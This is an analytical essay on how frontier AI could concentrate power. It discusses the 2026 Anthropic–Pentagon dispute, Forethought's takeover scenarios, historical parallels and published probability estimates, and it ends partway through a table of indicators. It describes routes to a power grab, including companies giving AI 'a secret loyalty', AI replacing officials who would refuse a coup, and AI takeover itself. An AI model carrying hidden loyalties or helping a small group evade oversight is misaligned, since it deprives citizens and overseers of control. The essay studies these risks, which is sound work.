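On 29 September, four days after losing in the D.C. Circuit, Anthropic signed an accord on superintelligence at the White House with Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. According to the Associated Press and NDTV Profit, the companies promised internal controls and outside auditors. The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, although Trump called it "morally binding". Gizmodo reported that on 4 October he chose his director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, to lead a new "Super Intelligence Force". An intelligence chief is well placed to monitor AI companies, but also to use their systems in secret.

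The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition and consumer law, is a more conventional check. On 30 September an official confirmed to Reuters that the commission was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers. Unlike the accord, its investigation can lead to orders that a company must obey. Within a week, the same government was excluding Anthropic from military contracts, investigating it and signing an agreement with it.

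Other Western governments have less control over the companies they rely on. Free Press Journal's *AI Power Concentrated In Private Firms Poses Strategic Challenge For Western Governments* summarises an article by Emanuele Rossi for the Politeia Research Foundation, which argues that states now depend on technology they often neither develop nor own. At the G7 summit in France in June 2026, Altman met separately with heads of government, as a visiting leader might. America's allies also depend on the US government, which can restrict their access to American AI. A dispute between the White House and a Californian company could therefore determine which systems the Italian or Canadian armed forces can use.

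### Three ways it could end

Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), a note published as work in progress, considers what would happen if an intelligence explosion left one AI project far ahead of everyone else. Such a project might be able to automate nearly the whole economy, build an army, disarm its rivals and stop others from developing similar AI. Its leaders could end up ruling the world in practice, even if they had not planned to. Forethought presents this as a possibility that depends on how fast, how long and how narrowly AI progress accelerates.

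If a company ran this project, it might overpower the state. Somebody has to decide whom the AI obeys when its instructions are unclear. If that person is the chief executive, Forethought thinks autocracy is likely. If the AI answers to the board, the chief executive could still outwit the directors, win them over or start ignoring them. Even if the board kept control, power would belong to the largest shareholders, a small part of society.

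Even so, Forethought considers a company less likely than a government to end up ruling the world. The company's own government starts with much more force, can monitor the company, and can take it over if it becomes too powerful. But this works only if officials notice in time and want to act. The Anthropic dispute shows that American officials will act quickly against a company over much less than a coup. It is little evidence that they would notice one, because Anthropic refused the government's terms in public. A company plotting a coup would agree to "all lawful uses" and give no cause for suspicion.

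A head of government might instead take control of the company's systems. He wouldn't have to defeat the police or the army, because they already take his orders. Forethought prefers a government project to a private one because democratic governments have more legitimacy and more experience of managing political power, but it warns that a project run by a single government could become an autocracy. No stronger domestic body can intervene when a government misuses AI, as the government can when a company does.

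Very few people made the decisions in February 2026. Two social media posts were enough for some federal agencies to start cutting off Anthropic within hours. However, Hegseth was asking to use Claude for lawful purposes, not to control its training. A leader who wanted future models to obey him personally would need help from the company's researchers, or AI that could do their work.

The company and the leader could also become allies, because the company has the AI and the leader has legal authority and armed force. Suppose a president expects to lose the next election, and a company faces a lawsuit that would break it up. The president drops the lawsuit and orders every ministry to use the company's AI. In return, the company helps him watch his opponents and gives them a slightly worse version of its model. The official who should investigate the company reports to the president, and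 the president's investigators use the company's software.

An alliance would probably be the easiest of these outcomes to begin, because neither side has to beat the other and much of the early work would look like ordinary government business. It would be harder to maintain, because the president could seize the company once he had used it to secure his position, and the company could give its AI a secret loyalty to protect itself from him. Rival developers or the company's own staff might also expose the arrangement. Governments have bought weapons from private firms for centuries without abolishing elections, so cooperation alone is poor evidence of a plot. Secret exemptions from the law, or help against domestic opponents, would be much better evidence.

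### What if an autocracy gets ahead?

In an autocracy, the ruler may already control the courts, the police and the largest companies. An AI company there would have much less chance of refusing him, and would find it harder to win a case like Anthropic's. The ruler could use AI to strengthen his control at home without overtaking other countries. To dominate the democracies, he would need a military or economic advantage that they couldn't match.

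Estimates of how far Chinese AI trails American AI vary widely. Rossi notes that CAISI put the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the best American models. DeepSeek, using different tests, reported results close to those of American systems released about two months earlier.

But a country can lead in developing AI and still be slower to use it. Suppose a democracy is eight months ahead but takes 24 months to get a new model into its armed forces, while an autocracy takes 12. The autocracy has an equivalent model in service after 20 months, four months before the democracy. Rossi similarly worries that the West may lose its technological lead before it can turn that lead into military strength. He reports that Beijing is speeding up its military use of AI in logistics, decision support and autonomous systems.

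Supporters of the Pentagon can use this argument against Anthropic, since restrictions and lawsuits both cause delay. The argument has some merit, but people can also use it to justify almost any concentration of power at home. If a democracy gave its leader unrestricted control over AI to stay ahead of a dictatorship, its citizens could lose their freedom even if the country stayed ahead.

Other countries probably wouldn't wait passively for either outcome. Forethought warns that a country afraid of being dominated might steal the leading project's models, cut corners on safety or attack the project. These responses could prevent one ruler from dominating the world, but some could also start a war.

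### What would restrain a government that controls frontier AI?

Congress could do the most, because it writes the laws that determine what "all lawful uses" means. It could refuse to fund a project, or ban particular kinds of surveillance or autonomous weapons so the public wouldn't have to rely on a supplier's terms. But legislators need to know what the government is doing. The law in the California case required Hegseth to explain his decision to committees of Congress, and his letters left out any less drastic measures he had considered. According to an item beside Defense Daily's *Project Meridian Activities ‘Have Been Entirely Opaque,’ Judge Says*, Trump has also told federal contractors to notify the White House and work with it when Congress asks them for information.

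The states have their own police and courts, and run their own elections. A president who wanted to cancel an election would need many state officials to cooperate or would have to replace them. But states have little say over how federal agencies and the armed forces use AI, so the states would be a stronger obstacle to a leader trying to stay in office than to one quietly building up his AI workforce.

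Foreign countries could threaten to withhold the equipment needed to make advanced chips unless the leading country shared its AI. The Netherlands and Taiwan are best placed to do so, because of ASML's machines and TSMC's factories. But the threat would mainly affect future chips, and both countries depend on the United States for their defence. If several democracies ran a joint project, the others could resist a member that became authoritarian. But such a project might include the whole chip supply chain, which would leave outsiders with less influence over it. Its members would not be immune to authoritarianism either. Forethought cites a survey in which 31% of people in the countries most likely to join thought that rule by a strong leader or the military would be good, compared with 64% across all 24 countries surveyed.

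AI developers can refuse to supply a government, but one refusal does little when others will sell. If all of them refused the same use, the government could not simply switch suppliers. Employees of OpenAI and Google supported Anthropic in the Washington case, according to Clearinghouse, even though OpenAI was selling AI to the Pentagon. But the ruling in that case makes refusal riskier. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports Anthropic's warning that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for turning down Pentagon demands.

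The courts have been the most visible restraint on the government so far. Lin suspended the measures within a month, and the government obeyed her order while continuing to defend the measures. But judges tend to defer to the executive on national security, and a president can influence the courts through appointments. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* notes that Trump appointed both judges in the Washington majority, although this doesn't show that's why they ruled in his favour. Courts are also slow. Lin's final judgment came six months after Trump's announcement, which could be too late during an intelligence explosion. And a court order restrains the government only if officials, or the AI that replaces them, carry it out.

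## Why might power stay spread out?

Courts, legislatures and rival companies might stop a small group from using AI to take control. How much their efforts matter depends partly on how far technology determines the kind of society people live in.

### Does technology decide who rules?

Technological determinism is the view that technology shapes society much more than society shapes technology. Karl Marx wrote its most famous slogan in 1847: the hand-mill produces a society with feudal lords, and the steam-mill produces a society with industrial capitalists. Smith (1994), in *Does Technology Drive History?*, credits Marx with starting the modern debate and the economist Robert Heilbroner with renewing it.

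In *Do Machines Make History?*, Heilbroner (1967) argued that inventions come in a roughly fixed order. Different inventors often make the same discovery at about the same time, and nobody tried to get power from the atom in 1700. Inventors have to wait for scientific knowledge and other industries to advance far enough. James Watt and Matthew Boulton, for example, struggled to make a steam engine's piston fit its cylinder.

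AI seems to fit this pattern. Allan Dafoe, who studied determinism as an academic and now directs frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, told 80,000 Hours in 2025 that researchers had some of the main ideas behind today's AI long before computing was cheap enough to make them useful. Once it was, somebody was likely to find out what those ideas could do.

Even if somebody was bound to build a machine, we can't tell from that who will control it. Heilbroner thought that a steam-powered factory needs workers who arrive when the machinery starts and managers who coordinate them, but the Soviet Union ran similar factories without capitalists. He therefore favoured a "soft determinism", and thought nobody could say whether the computer would bring "the latter-day capitalist or the commissar". He was sure only that it would bring technicians and bureaucrats, which now looks doubtful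 because AI may do their work.

Heilbroner also thought that societies influence where a technology takes hold. France and England tried making machines from interchangeable parts before America did, but the method succeeded in America, where the government supported it and labour was expensive. He concluded that technological determinism is mainly a problem when technology changes quickly and public control over it is still rudimentary.

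### When competition removes the choice

Dafoe argues that military and economic competition "forces us through" the door that technology opens, whereas defenders of human choice say we can decide whether to enter. A country can ignore a new technology as long as its neighbours ignore it too. But if one neighbour uses it to grow richer or build a stronger army, the others have to follow or risk losing land and markets. The uses that bring wealth and military strength therefore tend to spread, whatever most people would have preferred. This can happen without war, because governments see the danger coming and adapt in advance.

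Dafoe's main example is Japan. In the seventeenth century its rulers, the Tokugawa shoguns, brought gunmaking under central control and paid gunsmiths not to make guns. Dafoe goes too far in saying Japan lost the technology altogether, since many lords kept stocks of firearms. But the shoguns kept Western industry and weapons out for about two centuries, helped by the sea around Japan. In 1853 the American Commodore Matthew Perry arrived with steamships and cannon to demand trade, and promised to bring more ships the following year. Within about fifteen years the shogun had fallen, and Japan's new leaders set out to learn everything they could from the West.

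How long a country can refuse a technology depends on how much growth it gives up by doing so. Suppose two countries start with economies of the same size. One refuses the technology and grows at 2% a year, while the other adopts it and grows faster.

| Growth of the country that adopts | Years until its economy is twice as large |
|---|---|
| 3% | 71 |
| 7% | 14 |
| 12% | 7 |
| 32% | 3 |

A country could keep its old ways for a lifetime if they lowered its annual growth by one percentage point, but only for a few years if they lowered it by ten. It also matters whether the stronger country wants to use its strength. Canada still makes its own laws, though its economy is less than a tenth the size of the United States'. Dafoe accepts that military competition has declined a lot, which leaves countries more room for choice than the shoguns had.

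Dafoe's argument gives a good reason to expect countries to adopt AI even if their citizens dislike it, but much less reason to expect a handful of people to end up in control. This is because competition rewards whatever works, and sometimes centralisation does. Dafoe mentions that Britain gave up its local power stations, which arguably suited its democracy better, when they became too expensive compared with a national grid. But the Soviet Union's central planners fell behind economies in which millions of people made their own decisions. And if one group did defeat all its rivals, competition would no longer force it to do anything.

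### People have fought over machines before

Marx's hand-mill is a good example of how people contest a technology. Many medieval English lords owned water-mills and charged their tenants to use them, so they tried to stop the tenants from grinding grain at home. At St Albans an abbot confiscated people's hand-mills and paved a floor with the stones. During the revolt of 1381, rebels tore up the floor and carried away the pieces.

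In *Power and Progress* (2023), the economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson argue that struggles like this decide who benefits from new technology. In the early decades of Britain's industrial revolution, factory workers' hours grew longer and their real wages hardly rose. Most workers gained only later, when new industries such as railways created new kinds of jobs, and when trade unions and a wider right to vote gave workers more influence. In the American South, the cotton gin, a machine for cleaning cotton, enriched planters and helped slavery spread. Acemoglu and Johnson think today's developers put too much effort into replacing and monitoring workers. They say governments and the public could push developers to build AI that makes workers more useful instead.

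This history shows that people can change who gains from a technology, though it can take generations. British workers won partly because factory owners needed them, and AI could take that leverage away.

People who think the outcome is already fixed have little reason to join such a struggle. Technology and Society's *Is the AI “Revolution” the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* (2026) quotes Gabrielle Hecht and Michael Thad Allen, who point out that when influential people believe in determinism, their belief has real consequences even if determinism is false. Dafoe answers that people who want to shape history also need an accurate idea of what they can change, or they will work on changes that competition will undo.

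### Slow adoption and widely shared defences

In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compared AI to electricity, the car and the internet. These inventions changed society a great deal, but gradually. Factories took about forty years to gain much from electric motors, because owners had to redesign the buildings and the work. In slides based on the essay, Narayanan expects AI's transformative effects to unfold "over decades".

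Slow adoption would help keep power spread out. Suppose a developer builds AI that could run a tax office, but the office needs five years to test it, rewrite its procedures and retrain its staff. If rivals match the AI within six months, the office can choose among several suppliers long before it depends on any of them. Voters and legislators also have time to object.

But slow adoption doesn't protect equally against every danger. A plotter who wants robots in the army has to wait for the army to buy them, whereas a hacker can attack at once. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* that an attacker can do harm without waiting for organisations to adopt AI.

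Kapoor and Narayanan's answer to attackers is resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and adapt to it. For example, anyone has for years been able to download programs that find software flaws on a scale no human could match. Attackers could use these programs, but so could the people who maintained the software, who had better access to their own systems. The programs became a standard defence. Kapoor and Narayanan contrast resilience with keeping dangerous AI in a few hands, which depends on a single chokepoint and fails everywhere once somebody gets past it.

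Widely shared AI could also make a power grab harder. If ministries, newspapers, courts and opposition parties all have capable AI, a plotter who takes over one developer can't leave them defenceless unless they all rely on its models. But building such defences takes a lot of work by many organisations. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the US government is not known for doing this well, and that many schools, hospitals and power grids are poorly defended.

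The word "normal" has misled some readers. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* explains that Narayanan and Kapoor don't expect adapting to AI to be easy or everyone to benefit equally. They think its effects are impossible to foresee, so institutions need to react quickly rather than trust predictions. Their original essay lists the concentration of power among the risks that become more important if AI is a normal technology.

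Other critics understand the argument but reject the comparison with earlier technologies. The journalist Derek Thompson agrees that AI has affected jobs slowly so far. But according to Kapoor and Narayanan, Thompson (2026) argues in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* that AI is abnormal because it can develop dangerous abilities that even its makers didn't expect. *AI is Not Normal Technology* objects that a gradual start doesn't prove that AI will go on behaving like earlier inventions. *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer?* points out that when machines replaced muscles, people could still earn a living with their brains, and asks what they will do if machines replace those too. This last objection seems the most important for the distribution of power, because AI could make governments independent of their citizens even if it spreads as slowly as electricity, which never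 posed that threat.

### Atomic bombs, trusts and printing presses

From 1945 to 1949 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, and it did not use them to rule the world. The philosopher Bertrand Russell suggested threatening the Soviet Union with war to make it accept international control of the bomb, but the United States did not do so. Soviet-backed communists took over Czechoslovakia in 1948, and when the Soviet Union blockaded West Berlin a few months later, the United States and its allies supplied the city by air. In August 1949 the Soviet Union tested its own atomic bomb, which its spies had helped it build.

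American leaders had practical reasons for restraint. The United States had only about 13 atomic bombs in mid-1947 and about 50 a year later. The Soviet army could have overrun much of Western Europe, and the American public wanted its soldiers home. Many officials also expected the nuclear monopoly to last much longer than it did.

A monopoly on advanced AI might be more useful to a would-be ruler than a monopoly on nuclear weapons, because a bomb can't govern a city, run its factories or design a better bomb. *Engines of power*, which Dafoe wrote with Jeffrey Ding, argues that AI has more in common with electricity than with nuclear weapons, and criticises researchers for treating it as a narrow advance. A technology with so many uses offers more kinds of power, but it is also harder to keep secret because so many organisations need it. Kapoor and Narayanan argue that controls on nuclear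 weapons work partly because bombs need enriched uranium, and that AI has no such physical bottleneck. Advanced chips are closer to a bottleneck than Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge, although chips limit who can train a frontier model more than who can run an existing one.

The industrial trusts of the late nineteenth century resemble AI companies more closely. By about 1880, John D. Rockefeller's Standard Oil refined around 90% of America's oil. Congress passed the Sherman Act against monopolies in 1890, but five years later the Supreme Court let one company keep control of nearly all the country's sugar refining. The Court did not order Standard Oil's break-up until 1911, after the journalist Ida Tarbell had exposed the company's methods. By then, competitors and new oil fields had cut its share to less than two-thirds.

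Journalists, legislators, courts and competitors together curbed Standard Oil, which had looked unbeatable, but it took them more than two decades, and the break-up made Rockefeller even richer. An AI company might be much harder to curb. Standard Oil sold lamp oil to government offices, but a company whose AI wrote those offices' letters, guarded their buildings and advised their lawyers could learn of an investigation before it began.

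Printing weakened the Catholic Church, one of the most powerful institutions in Europe. When Johannes Gutenberg began printing with movable type around 1450, the Church welcomed the press and used it to produce indulgences, certificates that promised relief from punishment for sin. But the Church couldn't control what everyone else printed, and from 1517 Martin Luther's attacks on indulgences spread quickly through Germany. In her profile for 80,000 Hours, Hadshar says the press helped shift power from the Church towards city merchants. Kings also used the press to print laws and propaganda, and in 1586 the English government restricted printing to London and two universities.

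Skilled craftsmen could build a printing press, and a printer who fell out with one prince could move to the next town. But nobody can build a frontier AI model in a workshop. People who use open-weight models have some of the printers' freedom, but they still depend on the few companies willing to publish them.

These comparisons may also be too optimistic, because other technologies did help a few countries dominate many. In the late nineteenth century, steamships, machine guns and quinine helped a few European states conquer most of Africa in about thirty years. Their empires fell apart within a century, but only after several generations of Africans had lived under colonial rule.

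### Why powerful people might prevent a takeover

Hadshar thinks extreme concentration of power is a serious danger, but she gives several reasons why it might not happen. AI may never become good enough at persuasion or AI research to give anyone an overwhelming advantage. Developers might improve their models more by running them longer on each question than by training larger ones, and more companies could then afford to compete. Good AI advisers might narrow the gap between ordinary people and experts. Governments could use AI to learn what citizens want in much more detail than they can from elections.

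She also thinks existing laws and institutions might be enough, because so many people have an interest in defending them, including most of the people who are powerful today. A senator, a newspaper owner and the head of a bank may agree on very little, but all of them would lose if one AI company or one president took control of everything.

Suppose ten people share power equally. If one of them tries to take it all, the other nine have a strong reason to stop him and together have nine times his strength. But six of them could combine against the other four, raising each of the six's share from 10% to about 17%. They might hold back because four of the six could later turn on the remaining two. Self-interest therefore protects well against a lone dictator but less reliably against a small group.

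It also works only if people can tell what is happening. Hadshar fears that fast progress, secrecy and biased AI advisers could keep them from seeing it. She also warns that people who expect their rivals to seize power may try to seize it first.

### Could AI weaken governments instead?

The economist Samuel Hammond expects AI to weaken governments, which is almost the opposite of rule by one small group. In his 2023 essay series *AI and Leviathan*, he argues that cheap AI will give individuals and companies abilities that only large organisations used to have, and that governments will adapt too slowly.

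For example, a city's planning office might receive 200 objections a year. If AI lets any resident produce fifty pages of competent legal argument in a minute, the office might receive 20,000. It could use AI to answer them, but its own purchasing rules might delay that for years. Meanwhile, it would stop making decisions, and people would look for ways around it. Hammond expects private organisations to take over many jobs that governments now do.

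Hammond and the researchers who fear AI-enabled coups disagree mainly about who will have the best AI. A ruler will struggle to watch and control millions of people if everyone has it, but he can manage them more easily than any ruler before him if only he has it. The answer could differ between countries, and it could change if a government alarmed by its own weakness restricted AI and expanded surveillance.

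Even if Hammond is right, power might not spread to ordinary people. After Somalia's government collapsed in 1991, warlords took over much of the country. A government too weak to process planning applications may also be too weak to stop an AI company from breaking the law, so some of the protection against a corporate takeover would disappear.

### Is there enough time to adapt?

Societies needed decades to adapt to factories and trusts, and Hadshar worries that AI may progress too fast for them to do it again. Courts can be slow. The US government sued Google over its search monopoly in October 2020, and a judge didn't decide on remedies until September 2025. If AI took over AI research during a case like that, the company being sued might be far more powerful by the end of the case than at the start.

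This objection is strong against relying on new laws and long trials, but weaker against restraints that already exist. The United States had no federal competition law when Standard Oil was growing, and now it has more than a century of experience with one. A general can refuse to join a coup on the day someone asks him. In the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon, a judge suspended the government's measures within a month. Two writers in Breakthrough Journal, who say they have no special knowledge of AI, argue from their experience of environmental debates that new risks usually resemble old ones more than people think, and that remedies are more readily available.

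The objection also depends on AI changing institutions nearly as fast as it improves. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that adoption will be slow, voters and legislators will have decades to respond. They were slow to respond to earlier technologies, so they may act too late if adoption is faster.

Anyone who says that AI *will* end in rule by a few people has to rule out every realistic way power could stay spread out, and nobody has. That doesn't make rule by a few unlikely. Hadshar thinks it is far from guaranteed but likely enough to be among the world's most pressing problems. To call it unlikely, we would need good reason to expect the restraints to hold, and an intelligence explosion could overwhelm several of them at once.

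## How likely is a power grab, and how good are the estimates?

Hadshar says that rule by a few people is far from guaranteed but likely enough to worry about, which one reader could take to mean a 2% chance and another a 40% chance. Very few people have published a number. Those who have were forecasting different outcomes over different periods, so their figures are easy to misquote.

### What the 23% estimate covers

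*Paths to extreme power concentration* (nonplus, 2026), an analysis for Forethought's newsletter, gives the most specific estimate, a chance of about 23% that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future.

This estimate assumes that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person, arrives this century. It also assumes that developers solve alignment, so that AI does what its controllers intend. Anyone who doubts either assumption should multiply 23% by the chance that both hold. Some invented values show how much difference this makes:

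| Chance of superintelligence this century | Chance that developers then solve alignment | Chance that both happen and fewer than 25 people end up in control |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 90% | 20% |
| 80% | 50% | 9% |
| 50% | 20% | 2% |

The total risk would be somewhat higher in each case, because a few people might also take control with weaker or less reliable AI.

By assuming that developers solve alignment, nonplus leaves out the danger of AI itself taking over, which some experts consider larger. Paul Christiano, a former head of safety at CAISI, now sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation but speaks only for himself on this subject. In *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026), he puts the chance of an AI takeover at about 50% if people built AI as fast and as easily as they could. He expects the risk to stay very high even with realistic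 policies. His figure should not be added to the 23%. If AI took over in half of all futures and the 23% applied to the other half, a few people would end up in control in about 12% of all futures.

The 23% is for a small group controlling humanity's future, which is also different from a power grab. A general who used AI to seize one small country would have carried out a power grab, but he wouldn't control humanity's future. A ruler who already governs an autocracy could come to dominate the world because his country overtook the others, without seizing anything at home. The estimate also depends on the limit of 25 people. A ruling committee of 24 would count and a committee of 30 would not, though life under them might be much the same.

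Most of the risk in nonplus's estimate involves a head of government. The two largest routes are an autocracy that overtakes the democracies in AI, and a democratic leader who teams up with a leading AI company. Routes that involve only the head of a company add up to about 8%, mainly because the company's own government could notice and stop an attempt.

Some people worry more about companies. Gautam Mukunda, a Bloomberg columnist, compares AI companies to the British East India Company, which governed much of India for over a century and had an army of about 260,000, roughly twice the size of Britain's own. In his column, reprinted in Bulgarian as *AI компаниите се борят за властта на правителствата*, he adds that almost a quarter of members of the House of Commons held the company's shares or took its money in the 1770s. Britain nationalised the company after the Indian uprising of 1857.

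This example fits nonplus's ranking better than it first appears. For most of its history the company had its government's support, so it looks more like an alliance between a company and a state than a company acting alone. That government could also stop the company, and eventually did. But Britain took a very long time to step in, which is a reason not to make the company-only share too small.

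### How much depends on guesswork

The ranges around the 23% are wide, as nonplus acknowledges. The figure combines gut estimates of the whole risk with a simple model whose inputs are also gut estimates, though more detailed ones.

Models of this kind are very sensitive to their inputs. Suppose a route to power has three steps, and a forecaster guesses that their chances are 60%, 50% and 40%. Multiplying these gives the whole route a 12% chance. Raising each guess by ten percentage points would give 21%, and lowering each by ten points would give 6%. Hardly anyone can tell a 50% chance from a 60% chance on a question like whether an army would notice a hidden loyalty in its software.

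Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* criticises predictions of AI catastrophe for seeming precise and empirical when their assumptions are doubtful. Its main target is the fear that AI will escape human control, but one of its examples is also relevant to estimates of a power grab. A 2025 RAND Corporation study of how AI might cause human extinction ruled out nuclear war because there aren't enough warheads, but considered it plausible that AI could secretly produce powerful greenhouse gases on a huge scale. *p(Doom) Is Stupid* asks why an AI that could do this couldn't also make more warheads.

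A forecast of power grabs could contain the same kind of inconsistency. For example, a forecaster might assume that officials will notice a company becoming too powerful, but that legislators won't notice a president doing the same. This difference may be justified, because a president can hide behind secrecy laws and controls the investigators. But the forecaster should explain why, since the ranking of the routes depends on it.

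Splitting a forecast into routes does make it easier to find out where people disagree, which a single gut estimate doesn't. A reader who thought company-only routes were half as likely as nonplus does would lower the total only from 23% to 19%, and one who ruled them out completely would still be left with 15%. Getting below 10% would also require rejecting much of the case about heads of government.

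### Links that hold together and routes that add up

The chain of events behind the outcome claim has five links, from the high cost of frontier AI to lasting control. Suppose a forecaster adds a sixth at the beginning, that AI becomes capable enough to do most human work. If the six links are independent and each has an 80% chance, the whole chain has a 26% chance. If each has a 50% chance, that falls to less than 2%. Each added link lowers the product, so someone who wanted to make the outcome seem remote could keep adding them.

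But the links aren't independent, because an intelligence explosion would make several of them more likely at once. Suppose there is a 50% chance of one. If it happens, each link has a 98% chance of holding, and if it doesn't, each has a 62% chance. The average chance for each link is still 80%, but the chance that all six hold is now much higher:

| Average chance of each link | Chance with an explosion | Chance without one | All six, if independent | All six, with this common cause |
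|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 98% | 62% | 26% | 47% |
| 50% | 90% | 10% | 1.6% | 27% |

In the lower row, the common cause makes the outcome about 17 times as likely. A forecaster who multiplies six cautious guesses without accounting for a common cause could therefore greatly underestimate the probability.

One link can also make another less likely to hold. If a company pulls far ahead of its rivals, its government may become alarmed and take it over. A longer lead could therefore make the company's head less likely to end up in charge, and it might make the head of government more likely to.

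The total chance of a power grab can be substantial even if each route to it is unlikely. Forecasters can add the chances of the different routes without counting any outcome twice, because at most one group can end up controlling humanity's future. Ten routes with a 2% chance each add up to 20%. A good objection to one route, such as secret loyalties, doesn't reduce the chance of another, such as a president openly ordering his AI officials to ignore a court.

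*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* argues that blocking an essential step in one pathway to catastrophe reduces the risk from that pathway, but that a claim about the overall risk also requires examining the alternative pathways and the weaknesses they share. The paper declines to estimate the probability of extinction and warns that multiplying a standard list of factors would hide important differences between the pathways.

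The slow loss of power that Kulveit and colleagues describe is hard to include in such a calculation. It would count towards the 23% if it left a dozen people in charge of everything, but not if it left companies and ministries running on AI with nobody in charge, even though most people would have lost just as much influence.

### Would a simulation be more reliable?

A simulation's results depend on what the modeller assumes about how people will react, though the dates and curves it can produce make it look more objective than a list of guesses.

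Suppose a group of AI companies starts with 10% of all economic power, and its share grows by 20% a year. After four years, new laws take effect that would reduce this growth rate by 25 percentage points if officials enforced them fully. But the companies lobby against enforcement, and the modeller has to guess how much of it their lobbying prevents.

| Enforcement cancelled by lobbying | Yearly growth of the group's share under the new laws | When the group's share reaches 60% |
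|---|---|---|
| None | −5% | Never |
| 20% | 0% | Never |
| 50% | 7.5% | After about 19 years |
| 90% | 17.5% | After about 11 years |

Whether the group comes to dominate the simulated economy depends on a guess about how much influence over the law its wealth brings. This guess is also the hardest one to base on evidence. A modeller can find out how much AI companies spend on lobbying, but not how much enforcement the money prevents. In the 2026 elections, donors from the industry spent heavily and often got little for it. If the modeller assumes that influence over the law rises automatically with wealth, a takeover is almost certain from the start, however carefully the rest of the simulation is based on real data.

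The example also treats rival companies as one group, although Anthropic and the president of OpenAI funded opposite sides in the same elections. A 60% share split among ten companies that compete for customers and disagree about regulation is very different from a 60% share held by one company. A simulation like this is more useful for finding which assumptions matter most than for predicting when anything will happen.

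### What 272 experts thought

The largest survey on the subject is a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's ratings and reasons, and can then change their answers. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, ran three rounds with 272 experts in late 2025. They asked about 24 risks, including one they called power centralization. Experts rated the severity only of risks within their expertise. Many of the experts are also listed as authors, though a smaller team designed the study and analysed the answers.

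On a scale from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic), power centralization scored 3.47, the fourth-highest of the 24 risks. The top three all scored 3.49, so its exact rank means little. When the experts chose the three risks that most concerned them, 23.5% included power centralization. Only the combined category of weapons and cyberattacks was chosen more often, at 26.8%.

The experts also estimated the chance of catastrophic harm from power centralization by late 2030. Their average was 18% (95% confidence interval: 12% to 25%) if governments and companies took no new precautions, and 11% if they took practical and cost-effective ones.

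This five-year estimate of 18% covers more than dictatorship. The description that experts read included any concentration of power and resources that leads to an unfair distribution of benefits and more inequality. Harm counted as catastrophic if it caused more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or civilisation-scale damage such as a global collapse of democracy. An AI cartel that overcharged its customers by more than $100 billion would therefore qualify. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that these thresholds may not be equally severe, and that permanent authoritarian rule might be comparable to 100 million deaths rather than one million.

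Estimates are very different when the threshold for a catastrophe is stricter. Saeri and colleagues compare their results with forecasting tournaments in which a catastrophe had to kill about 800 million people. Participants put the chance by 2030 at between 0.01% and 0.35%. The questions differ too much for the gap to show that either group was wrong, but a reader who doesn't know how "catastrophic" was defined could end up with an estimate fifty times too high or too low.

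The scale may have influenced the experts' answers. They divided their probability among five levels of harm, and somebody with no opinion might give 20% to each. Even with precautions in place, the experts gave the catastrophic level an average of at least 5% for each of the 24 risks, which may partly reflect a reluctance to give any level a very low probability. But they didn't simply divide their probability evenly, since that would have produced an average severity of 3 rather than 3.47.

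The experts thought precautions would help less against power centralization than against some other risks. For competitive dynamics, the danger that developers racing one another will release unsafe systems, they estimated that precautions would cut the chance of catastrophe from 17% to 7%. One participant explained the difference by saying that "the same entities developing AI are often best positioned to capture its benefits". But Saeri and colleagues deliberately left the precautions vague, so some experts may have imagined a few voluntary standards and others a powerful regulator.

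The 272 experts also do not provide 272 separate pieces of evidence. Their explanations relied on familiar arguments about the cost of compute, self-reinforcing advantages, and companies that turn profits into political influence. If those arguments are wrong, many of the experts are probably wrong too.

Far fewer people study extreme power concentration in detail. *extreme power concentration a map and research directions* lists Forethought, Formation Research and EuroSafeAI as the main organisations, plus scattered work by others. People who think the idea is far-fetched rarely spend months estimating its probability, so the published estimates probably come from people who were already worried. Those estimates could still be right, but their average would be a poor guide to what a more varied group would conclude.

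### What past coups can tell us

Another way to estimate the risk is to look at past coups. Roughly half of the coup attempts since 1950 have succeeded, but most attempts were in poor countries or under authoritarian governments. Successful military coups in rich, long-established democracies have been extremely rare. In February 1981, armed officers seized the parliament in Spain, then a young democracy. The king went on television and ordered the army to defend the constitution, and the coup collapsed within a day.

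A record with no successful coups can't rule out a small risk. Suppose thirty rich democracies each go fifty years without one, a combined 1,500 years. If the true risk were 0.2% a year in each country, there would still be a 5% chance of such a record. At that rate, each country would have about a 5% chance of a successful coup over the next 25 years, and the chance of at least one among the thirty would be 78%.

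Counts of military coups also leave out leaders who dismantle democracy from within, as in Venezuela. Those cases are harder to date and classify, but they are closer to the routes that make up most of nonplus's estimate.

The larger problem is that AI could change the conditions that produced the historical record. If AI could replace the people who would refuse to join a coup, as Forethought argues, the record will go from a good guide to a poor one once armies and ministries no longer consist mostly of humans. How long someone can rely on it therefore depends on when they expect that change.

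### What would count as evidence?

Nobody will be able to check a forecast about the whole century for a long time, and no forecaster has a track record on questions like this one. But readers can watch each of the five links separately and decide in advance what would make the claim about the outcome more or less convincing.

| Link | What to watch | Latest reading | Would support the claim | Would count against it |
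|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few can afford frontier AI | Number of companies with a frontier model | At least three | All but one drop out | A newcomer without a rich backer joins them |
| One gains a lasting lead | Time rivals need to match the leader | A few months for released models | The lag stays the same while progress becomes several times faster | The lag shrinks as progress speeds up |
| AI replaces the people rulers need | Share of government revenue that comes from AI profits | Small: all corporate taxes averaged 11.5% of revenue in OECD countries in 2022 | It approaches the share that oil states get from oil | Wages and spending still pay for most public services after AI does most office work |
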